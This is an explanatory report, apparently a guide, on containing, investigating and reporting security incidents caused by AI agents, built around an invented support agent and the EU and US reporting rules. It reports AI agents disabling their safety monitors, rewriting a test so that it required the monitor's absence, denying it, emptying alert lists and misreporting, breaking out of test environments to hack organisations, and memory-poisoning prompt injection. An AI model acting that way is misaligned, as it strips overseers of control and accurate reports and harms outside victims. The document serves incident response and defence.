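| 1. Are refunds going out that nobody on duty can explain? | Block refunds at the broker, then ask 2 | Ask 3 | $42 an hour | Anyone on call |
| 2. Does the payment company list refunds that are missing from the shop's log? | Revoke the payment token, then ask 3 | Ask 3 | No automated refunds until finance issues a new token | On-call engineer |
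| 3. Has customer data leaked, or could an intruder be on the agent's machine? | Pause the whole agent and disable its identity, then ask 4 | Ask 4 | $208 an hour, or slow replies if nobody is free | On-call engineer for two hours, then the head of customer service |
| 4. Is there evidence that someone copied the signing key? | Replace the key and reject the old one | Review again in 30 minutes | All agents and some staff lose access for perhaps 15 minutes | Incident commander, or the engineer if nobody answers within five minutes |

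The figures lend Saul's point some support. Pausing the whole agent for ten hours overnight would cost about $2,080, slightly more than the most a thief could take in refunds in a day. If refunds are the only problem, it makes more sense to block them and let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries. The comparison doesn't work for customer data, because there is no daily limit on the harm from a leaked address. A possible intruder therefore justifies the larger cost, and the engineer in the timeline, who didn't yet know what was happening, was right to block everything.

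The people lower in the table can spend more of the shop's money, but none of them needs a meeting before acting. The five-minute rule in the last row matters most at night. Without it, the engineer might have to wait for the incident commander to answer the phone while a thief makes new tokens.

### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications log in with. The agents then used those applications' access inside the victims' organisations.

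Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a case from Microsoft's research in which an agent found a leaked secret in public code and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as the application the secret belonged to. The agent then tried to access Azure Key Vault, a service where companies keep passwords and keys. Its first batch of requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. It was taking data five minutes after it started its search.

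The article is sponsored content by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, but the timings are Microsoft's.

The victim had less than five minutes to respond. The five minutes began with a search of public code, which the victim could not see. The first sign in the victim's own records would have been a successful sign-in with a valid secret, which looks like normal application activity. Someone would have had to notice it, decide it was wrong and revoke the secret in the time left. The shop's staff responded well and still took five minutes from their alert to revoke the payment token. OpenAI's new rule allows staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false.

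Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* stresses that this is one observed case, not an average, and that a security team could answer an alert within a five-minute target and still find the information gone. Other cases vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports on a second Microsoft investigation, published on 1 December. The attackers queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, and within 13 minutes they had placed their own software on three more servers. Microsoft judged that an AI framework assisted parts of that attack, but found no proof that it ran without people.

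Slower thefts are also common enough to matter. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes intruders who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models. In one case, they made millions of model calls over about 24 hours before anyone revoked the leaked credentials. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the largest total reached $1 million. A person who revoked access within 30 minutes would have prevented nearly all of that loss.

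So human response is too slow to prevent a fast agent's first theft, but it can still prevent most of the harm that follows. In the Key Vault case, that harm could be considerable because a vault holds credentials. Responders have to revoke each one separately, and the thief could be using it in the meantime.

The victim's best chance came before the search began, while the secret was in public code, where leaked secrets often stay for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a scan of 224 million public repositories, using a copy of their code from August 2025. When the company tested the credentials in July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than 784 days. GitHub blocks uploads of credentials it recognises, but slightly over half of the working ones had a form it doesn't recognise. Truffle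 Security sells a scanner for such secrets, and a count of working credentials can't show how many give access to anything valuable. Even so, taking two years to revoke a key is a bigger problem than taking ten minutes to answer an alert.

Deleting the secret from the code doesn't help much, because the repository's history keeps the old version. In a test by GitGuardian, an agent searched an invented repository that contained nine planted credentials. In every run in which it investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the developer had removed in the next change. It then declined to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

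It is better to have no secret to leak. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let the cloud confirm an application's identity so that developers don't have to store a secret. Eurasia Review proposes that the system holding the data refuse any request outside an agreed task, as the shop's order system does, without waiting for someone to determine whether the requester is a criminal. Neither measure depends on how quickly someone responds to an incident.

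### Letting software respond

Software might be able to act within minutes when people can't. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which an agent detects and repairs its own incidents. A developer writes rules in plain English, each with a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful result, and a remedy that describes how to undo it. In one example, the trigger is the tool for running code, the check is whether someone has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

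After each tool call, the agent checks what just happened against the rules for that tool. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with OpenAI's GPT-5 on agents that write code, agents that do household tasks in a simulation and agents that use a web browser. AIR detected over 90% of incidents with each kind. Where repair was possible, it succeeded at a similar rate, and the new rules prevented repeats about as often. Checking took 7 to 12 seconds on average and repair took 10 to 26. Even at the slowest averages, the two together take about 38 seconds, which is far quicker than the shop's staff.

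AIR performed well on the incidents it was built to find. Xiao and colleagues wrote its rules by hand from the test sets' own descriptions of each risk, so the rules already covered the kinds of incident being tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to about 85% for the coding agent, and some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. The harm was irreversible in 18 of the coding agent's 25 kinds of incident. The browser agent caused only 47 incidents in 210 attempts, and most of the other attempts caused none because it couldn't do the task.

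AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. AIR's checks also made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer. Customers waiting for a refund probably wouldn't notice the extra seconds, but the added cost would be noticeable for a company running thousands of agents.

A deeper problem for containment is that AIR relies on the agent to judge its own actions. An agent that has just followed a hostile ticket may reread it and conclude that the refund was proper. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. AIR also can't detect a thief who uses a copied token from another machine, because there is no tool call for it to check. It can supplement the broker's block and token revocation, but can't replace either.

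Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *SecRespond* whether AI can find everything an intruder left behind. They broke into ten cloud machines using real attack methods and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received the copy and the security software's alerts, and had to reconstruct the attack and write a plan for repairing the machine. Three AI models graded the answers against 280 points that security experts had written.

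None of the 23 models found every problem and planned every repair on any of the ten machines. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%. On average, the models detected 75.4% of the graders' items about the intrusion itself, but only 58.8% of those about persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker keep access. The models were worse at planning repairs than at detecting problems because they tended to suggest the obvious first fix and leave out the rest.

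At 14:15 the shop's staff were searching for persistence, the ways an attacker could get back in. A responder that misses about four in ten of these will often declare a machine clean when it isn't. AI companies have replaced several of the models tested, and newer ones may do better. The agents also worked from a disk that was no longer changing, so the benchmark doesn't measure how they would handle an attacker who was still active.

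The two studies suggest automating the first containment steps and leaving the last ones to people, with AI as an assistant. Blocking refunds is a narrow action that staff can reverse, and a fixed rule can trigger it without a model's judgement. For example, the broker could block refunds after it sees five at exactly the limit within ten minutes. In the timeline, such a rule would have blocked refunds before 14:00 if they had come through the agent. For refunds that bypass the broker, the payment company would have to apply the rule, or the shop would have to monitor the payment company's records and revoke the token automatically.

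A false automatic block costs about $21 in staff time if a person reviews it within half an hour. On a night when nobody answers for an hour, a block could save the $800 that remained of the daily limit at 14:00, enough to pay for 38 false alarms. The comparison is less favorable for pausing the whole agent or replacing the signing key, so a person should make those decisions unless the evidence is unusually clear.

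An attacker could also shut down refunds on the busiest day of the year by sending tickets that lead to a run of $100 refunds, which would trigger the automatic block. The shop can limit the harm by having the rule block only refunds and send those requests to staff.

The program that responds to incidents needs credentials too, but it shouldn't have administrator access to everything. It should be able to block the agent's calls, disable the agent's identity and revoke its tokens, but not undo these actions or create new accounts. An intruder who took over the program could then cause an outage but couldn't use it to get back in.

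## Keeping evidence and deciding when to restart

After the old tokens stop working, the shop's staff still have to find out what the agent did and decide whether to switch it back on. Containment can destroy the evidence they need. If an engineer restarts the agent's machine, the model's input may disappear, and rebuilding the machine can also erase the logs. Blocking the agent at the broker is safer because it leaves the machine running. Before anyone rebuilds the machine, staff should copy the disk, the current input and any notes the agent has stored.

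### What an investigator needs

Besides the customer's ticket, the model's input includes the shop's instructions, earlier messages, documents the agent looked up and results from its tools. A hostile instruction could be in any of these. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving all of the input in a form nobody can alter without being noticed, because manipulated input may exist only briefly and leave no trace.

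An investigator also needs the exact versions of the model, runtime, instructions and tools. If the shop edited its instructions on Tuesday and the refunds went wrong on Wednesday, a record that gives only the model's name would not show the connection.

Some agents have a memory where they keep notes between tasks. During one conversation, an attacker can plant a false note that takes effect months later, when the agent is handling a harmless ticket. The organization should therefore log what the agent reads from and writes to memory, and keep old copies of any memory the agent can change.

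For tool calls, the log should contain the values the agent sent and the response it got. Logging is harder for agents that operate websites by clicking, because the position of a click is of little use unless the log also records what was clicked, such as a button that approves a payment.

The log should also record whose authority the agent used. The agent may have acted under its own identity or a customer's, and another agent may have passed it the task. Without this information, an investigator can't tell whether the agent had too much access or got around its limits.

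The payment company and the order system keep their own logs, which the agent normally can't edit. These logs record which requests arrived, but not why the agent sent them. Their timestamps may also differ from the shop's. If the payment company's clock is 40 seconds slow, a refund can appear to come before the ticket that caused it, so each request should carry an ID that appears in every log.

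### The September 2026 reporting study

No standard existed for reporting security incidents that involve agents when Pustozerova and colleagues published their proposal in September 2026. Two editors compared agents with other AI systems and drew on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The experts contributed within their own specialties and, according to the paper, don't necessarily agree with every part of it. The proposal is therefore a collection of informed opinion, and the group did not test the proposed reporting fields on real incidents.

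The proposal has 17 fields in three groups.

| What the fields describe | Fields |
|---|---|
| The agent and its steps | Messages with the user; reasoning text; origin and version of outside data; data read and changed; autonomy by design; autonomy in practice |
| Its abilities | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools used; effects on the operating system; identity; chain of delegation; authentication tokens |
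| Its parts | Planned arrangement of agents; actual arrangement; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. For example, a company may have designed its agent to ask a person before every deletion, but a user may have switched those prompts off. A report that described only the design would make the agent look better supervised than it was.

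The table has no separate fields for the model's version or the receiving system's log, so the shop would need to add them. The group also leaves open which fields should be mandatory. A shop with one agent could leave most of the last group of fields blank, but those fields would be essential for an incident like OpenAI's, in which agents communicated on a message board.

### A sample record for the support agent

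In this invented example, the shop requires a photo for any damage claim above $50. An accountant notices an $80 refund with no photo, and the investigator assembles the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Versions | Model release of 1 October, runtime 4.2, shop instructions 31 |
| Input | Ticket 88123, "My $80 lamp arrived cracked"; full input in a separate store |
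| Memory read | Note 212: customer 5120 never needs to send photos |
| Origin of the note | The agent wrote it on 3 June while handling ticket 61007 |
| Tool call | Refund $80 on order 30977 to the original card |
| Refused calls | None |
| Authority | The support agent's own payment token, number 7c41 |
| Human approval | Not required for refunds up to $100 |
| Payment company's log | $80 refund at 10:42:08, token 7c41, from the broker's address |
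| Agent's later explanation | "The customer supplied a photo" |

The payment company's entry matches the shop's own tool call, so there is no sign that a thief used the token elsewhere. The November ticket contains nothing suspicious. The memory note came from ticket 61007, where the customer had hidden an instruction telling the agent to write it. Deleting the November ticket would not have fixed the problem, and the investigator must also check the agent's other notes.

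The June ticket was 162 days old by then. If the shop had deleted its logs after 90 days, the investigator would have found the note but not its source. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, under rules that now start to apply in December 2027. Six months would have been enough here, with three weeks to spare. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attack built up gradually can last longer than that.

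### The agent's own explanation

The agent's explanation in the sample record is false, and real agents have given false accounts too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October.

In one incident, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy some software from an example. Another agent had told it never to disable the safety monitor. When the GPT-6 Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both it and the subagent took that as permission to drop the monitor. The new version also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked directly whether the agent had removed the monitor, it denied doing so.

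In the other case, a researcher told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to post in Slack while it gathered employee feedback there. A monitor stalled, and the agent eventually decided that the rule also covered automatic safety alerts. Its subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The agent then told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. This may have been accurate, but it didn't mention the emptied lists, which the researcher most needed to know about.

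OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for either agent's behaviour. Even without one, an investigator can know that the agent's own account isn't enough. The changed test and the emptied lists are better evidence because anyone can inspect them without asking the agent.

An agent's explanation is still worth saving, since it may point to the right file or reveal a misunderstanding. The reasoning it wrote before acting is usually more useful because it dates from the event itself. But Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs or hide its activity, and an attacker who knows the reporting fields can design an attack that leaves them looking normal. At least one copy of the log should therefore be stored where the agent can't write.

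### Running the agent again

If an investigator gives the agent the same ticket again, it may act differently because a language model usually selects its words partly at random. The model, its memory or the webpages it read may also have changed since the incident. If several agents were involved, the cause may be an unusual combination of their actions, even though each agent works properly alone.

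Suppose a hostile ticket succeeds once in 50 attempts. Ten reruns would show nothing wrong about 82% of the time, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the ticket was harmless. The investigator would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Reruns can help estimate how often an agent fails, but a few reruns without a failure can't rule out a cause. Reruns should take place in a test environment with no working payment token.

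Replaying a log is different because the model makes no new decisions. Hugging Face's replay of the July intrusion steps through the agents' recorded actions in their original order, so it can show what the agents did even if no model would ever repeat them.

### Privacy and secrets in the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an incident also contains home addresses, complaints about medical purchases and perhaps passwords that customers pasted in by mistake. European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend extensive logs but acknowledge this conflict and leave the right balance to future research.

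If the shop logged authentication tokens themselves, a thief who stole the log could use any that were still valid, much as the Drift thief searched support tickets for keys. The sample record contains only the token's number, which can be used to match it with the payment company's log but can't authorize anything. The shop can also keep full inputs in a separate encrypted store that few people may open.

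The report a company sends to others can contain much less than its log. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, technical reproduction and court cases. They also suggest that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text. Broad categories protect the company better, but another shop could learn very little from "unauthorised refund involving memory" about how to prevent the same attack.

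Publishing only totals can still reveal confidential information. If a regulator reports ten incidents in a category and a competitor submitted nine of them, the competitor can work out details of the tenth. An attacker might even break into a company hoping that the mandatory report will reveal its trade secrets.

National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile evidence preservation with privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. Otherwise, an automatic deletion job could remove the June ticket while lawyers are still discussing whether to keep it.

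### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, or NSA) issued the first joint federal guidance on agents that exceed their limits, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that summer that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

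| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access a task needs, and use fresh machines for each run where possible |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Set severity levels, run drills and work with outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Protection of monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and try to defeat the monitors in tests |
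| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the model, its environment and its logs, including refused calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restart | Rebuild, test the safeguards and replay the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell organisations whose systems the agents reached |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties and share further details voluntarily |
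| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

Much of the preparation is familiar security advice, but the advice on isolation is more specific to agents. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and watching especially for ways an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored. OpenAI's shared package server was the kind of channel this advice aims to close.

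### What counts as a control incident

According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions against its operator's explicit or implicit limits. It can happen during development, testing or everyday use, and it needn't involve hacking or harm an outsider. Their examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery.

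"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes prompt injection. For the same reason, the agencies exclude cases where someone planted a hidden trigger in the model.

The false note in the sample record therefore led to a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. A support agent that split a $900 refund into nine smaller ones to avoid a manager's approval would fit the definition of a control incident much better, if the shop considered the amount significant. If the broker blocked the attempt, it might be a near-miss, which the agencies define as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

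A cybersecurity incident is one that targets the system or its information, and a control incident is one that the AI system causes. An agent that breaks into another company can cause both, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Separating injections from control incidents helps investigators look in the right place. After an injection, they look for the hostile text and whoever wrote it, while a control incident leads them to examine the model's training, its instructions and the limits that failed. Some events will involve both, such as when an agent follows a planted instruction and then goes further than the attacker asked, so the organization should save the same evidence whatever it first suspects.

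### Evidence and shutdown under the practices

According to National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to preserve the evidence an investigation needs. This can include the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Investigators can use checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared. A shop that rents its model can't save either, so it needs its provider to keep the version available.

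The agencies also want organisations to keep records of calls that the safeguards refused. If the broker rejected a $900 refund just before the agent issued nine of $100 each, the rejected call would suggest that the agent was avoiding the limit. Without that record, the nine refunds might look like separate claims.

Logs should be time-stamped and hard to tamper with, and people should verify the key facts. If investigators use AI to read the records, the agencies recommend cross-checking the results with a model from a different family than the one that caused the incident. That would guard against the bias METR found when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the July records. However, a model from another company might share some of the same weaknesses.

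People can't realistically review everything. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models in tests because there is so much data. The guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. A person can still check a few decisive facts, such as which credential the agent used and whether the receiving system accepted it.

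The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures as well as agent misbehaviour. Such a policy might have helped in OpenAI's Slack case, which began when a monitor stalled. If the stall had automatically paused the agent, the agent couldn't have silenced the alerts. OpenAI has since instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable this monitoring, and plans to terminate any workload whose monitoring isn't demonstrably adequate.

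### When to restart

The seventh practice covers restarting, which OpenAI got wrong in July. The agencies recommend rebuilding from verified versions of the model, the software around it and its tool settings, and fixing or reporting the flaws the agent used. Before restarting, the organisation should check that its monitors, logs, shutdown controls, and network and permission limits work. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should approve the restart only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk, and the organisation should record that risk.

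At OpenAI, testing the rebuilt package server's outgoing connections would have had a good chance of exposing the agents' route to the internet. Replaying the agents' recorded actions might have given false reassurance about the message board, because their original file uploads might have failed, as intended, while messages in folder names still got through. Testers therefore need to repeat the recorded actions and also try new ways to reach the same result.

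For the shop's false memory note, a restart could follow these steps:

1. Compare the runtime, instructions and tool settings with approved copies, and replace anything that differs.
2. Restore the agent's memory from before 3 June, or delete the false note and have someone review every later one. Restoring is safer but loses five months of legitimate notes.
3. Add a rule at the broker that refuses a damage refund above $50 unless the ticket system contains a photo.
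4. Send the recorded $80 refund through a test copy of the broker, and confirm that it refuses the call. Then try variations, such as two $40 refunds for the same lamp.
5. Run the agent on the saved input, including the false note, at least 150 times with no access to real payments.
6. Revoke a spare token and confirm that the payment company refuses it. Stop the monitor and confirm that the agent stops too.
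7. Restart with read-only access, and restore refunds after a person has reviewed the first day's replies.

If the agent never requests the improper refund in 150 runs, the failure rate for that input is probably below 2%. The broker's rule is stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the model ignoring a false note. The rule can't verify that a photo is genuine, so the head of customer service should accept that risk in writing before the restart.

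If a company trains its model to avoid whatever triggered the alarm, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect. The shop doesn't train its model, so it can leave this to its provider.

### Criticism from the victims' side

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga argues that the practices focus too much on AI laboratories. Mitiga sells cloud security services to the kind of company the article says the agencies neglected, so it would benefit if more of these companies worried about the gap. The argument still deserves an answer, because readers can check most of it against the published practices.

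The article points out that Hugging Face and other victims of the summer's incidents were not training or testing the agents that reached them. It criticizes the definition of a control incident for leaving out prompt injection, a major risk for businesses that use agents. It also notes that the monitoring practice lists the model, the software around it, the machine and the network but not identity systems, which record the tokens and permissions an agent uses. A business that rents an agent may not have access to the vendor's record of the agent's reasoning, but it usually has its own logs of logins and data access.

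The agencies wrote these practices for a narrow problem. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes the focus as "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Prompt injection involves an attacker, so existing cybersecurity guidance applies. Eurasia Review argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices also refer to IR 8587, the guide to protecting tokens. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans broader guidance for incidents involving AI and may update its guide to managing logs.

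A laboratory can't cancel tokens in another company's systems. It can only tell the victim which ones its agents took. The practices are therefore hardly flawed for limiting revocation to credentials "under the organization's control", which is another of the article's complaints.

The reply is less convincing on identity logs, because laboratories need them too. For example, unusual requests involving accounts triggered OpenAI's alert on 19 July. The agencies could have added identity systems to the list of things to monitor in one line.

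The narrow audience also doesn't help victims whose evidence has expired. The article says companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, and it describes three delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. Only Google's delay exceeds 90 days, but OpenAI's would have left Australian investigators just six days to save the oldest records.

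## Who must be told, and when

An organisation that learns of a break-in 84 days late may have left stolen credentials valid that whole time. Often only the company whose agent broke in knows which credentials the agent saw, so the victim depends on that company for a warning. But laws written for AI mostly require reports to governments, and duties to warn the people at risk come mainly from data-breach law.

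### What each audience needs

Outside organisations that an agent reached usually have the most urgent decisions to make. According to National Law Review, the October federal practices call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it only used those systems to reach its final target. The practices also recommend giving those organisations' responders timelines and transcripts.

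The first warning can be short. It should identify each credential the agent could have read, without repeating the secret, and give the time and any place the agent copied the credential to. An invented example is: "At 04:20 UTC on 3 December our agent read a settings file on your reporting server. It contained the password for the account reports-read and a storage key ending in 9f2b. Treat both as stolen."

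Replacing a credential is sometimes the wrong remedy. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. The government has to narrow what the tokens permit, because the site would send any replacements to the next visitor. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands there, so the university needed to be told about the flaw first and then which credentials were exposed.

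Customers need to know which of their data leaked and whether they can do anything about it. Someone who once pasted a password into a support ticket has to change it but may not remember pasting it, so the notice should mention that the ticket contained a password. If only an address leaked, changing a password won't help, so a warning about fake delivery messages would be more useful.

Vendors need the time of the incident, the model version and the request IDs so they can save their records and check whether other customers have the same problem. They also need to know which of their keys were exposed, because they may be the only ones who can revoke them. Regulators need enough information to judge how serious the incident is and who else is at risk.

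The public can usually wait until the flaw is fixed, because an earlier announcement would also inform attackers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic did not name outside organisations in its October disclosure because some of them had asked it not to.

### The duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Binding now? |
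|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | The company that decides how the data is used | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to people at high risk | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
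| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes |
| California's frontier-model law (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

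For an ordinary business with an agent, the GDPR matters most. It covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosure of personal data, so the duty to report is the same whether an attacker steered the agent, a thief used its token or the agent attached the wrong file. The company can report before it knows the cause.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains how a model's provider can meet its duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the code, a provider whose model led to a serious incident sends the EU's AI Office a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. It then updates the report at least every four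 weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's law has a much narrower trigger. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not require a report when an agent breaks into a government server and reads its files.

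US federal requirements are less settled than the announcements suggest. Ghaffary reports that officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that eight days later Jay Clayton, head of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. The force has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations. Ignoring the October demand would displease the White House, but neither account identifies a law that a company would break by doing so.

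### Does Article 73 bind anyone yet?

Article 73 of the AI Act does not yet require anyone to report incidents. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change that. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under it, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus postponed. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

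Until then, no system has the high-risk status that would trigger a report. When EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the delayed duties. The Omnibus does not state this conclusion explicitly, so someone could contest it, but they would have to explain how a company can provide a high-risk system before the law defines one.

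Even after those dates, the rules will not apply to a high-risk system that was put on the market before they started, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Under the Omnibus, a company that makes both a model and a high-risk system built on it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

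### A leak from one support agent

Suppose the kettle shop is a Dutch company that rents its model from an American AI company. At 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, its staff confirm that the support agent has been attaching other people's order histories to its replies. The replies have exposed the names, addresses and purchases of 1,200 customers, some of whom bought medical products. The staff pause the agent and save its records.

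| Who reports | To whom | When, and what |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The Dutch data-protection authority | By 09:00 on Thursday: what happened, roughly how many people and records, the likely consequences, the remedy and a contact |
| The shop | Affected customers | Without undue delay, because exposed medical purchases probably create a high risk |
| The shop | The model company | At once: times, request numbers and model version |
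| The model company | The shop | Without undue delay, if it discovers the leak first |
| The model company | The EU's AI Office | Within 15 days under the code, if its model led to a serious incident |
| Nobody | An authority under Article 73 | No report |

The shop won't know everything by Thursday, but the GDPR allows it to send the remaining details in stages. It can report "about 1,200 people, cause unknown" and correct the number later.

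Strictly, the shop might only have to write to the customers at high risk, such as those with medical purchases, but writing to all 1,200 would be simpler and kinder. The message should make clear that no passwords leaked. Otherwise, many customers will change theirs unnecessarily. The shop should also ask the people who received someone else's order history to delete it.

Only the duty to report to the AI Office is uncertain. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right. Lawyers could disagree about whether a leak of 1,200 order histories qualifies. The cause also matters. If the shop gave its agent a token that opened every order, the model company can reasonably argue that the shop's permissions caused the leak. That argument would be weaker if a model update had started the same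 leak at dozens of shops.

Article 73 will probably never apply to this agent, which answers questions about kettles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives examples of fields where stand-alone systems count as high-risk, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the agent's work isn't close to any of them.

### What the vendor has to supply

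Under the GDPR, the shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The model company is a processor if it handles that data only on the shop's instructions. The controller has to notify the authority and the customers, even if the processor caused the breach.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but the law doesn't set a number of hours. European data-protection authorities generally consider the controller aware of the breach once the processor has told it. If the model company took five days to tell the shop, and the shop then used its full 72 hours, the authority would hear about the leak on the eighth day. If their contract required the model company to tell the shop within 24 hours, the authority would hear by the fourth day.

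The GDPR also requires the contract to oblige the processor to help with breach notifications, but it doesn't list the records an AI incident needs. The shop should get at least the following in writing:

- a contact at the vendor who answers at night and can preserve records immediately
- the logs of the shop's requests and the exact model version, kept for an agreed period
- a list of every key and connection the vendor holds for the shop, and who can revoke each
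- a prompt answer on whether the fault affects other customers
- permission to share the vendor's findings with regulators and affected people

National Law Review advises companies to check the terms on notice, cooperation, indemnity and confidentiality in their contracts with model developers. The confidentiality terms are easy to overlook, but if they cover the developer's logs, a company may be unable to explain to its own customers what happened.

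From December 2027, the AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The rule won't help the shop, because its agent isn't high-risk. A small retailer also has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can compare companies' standard terms before choosing a supplier.

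### How long AI companies took in 2026

The two most quoted delays of 2026 measure different things. Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false police tip, while OpenAI's 84 days ran from a break-in to the first notice. The table lists detection and notification separately.

| Incident | Before the company found it | From discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
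| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic: earliest of three company break-ins disclosed in July | About 3 months | About 4 days | About 3 months |

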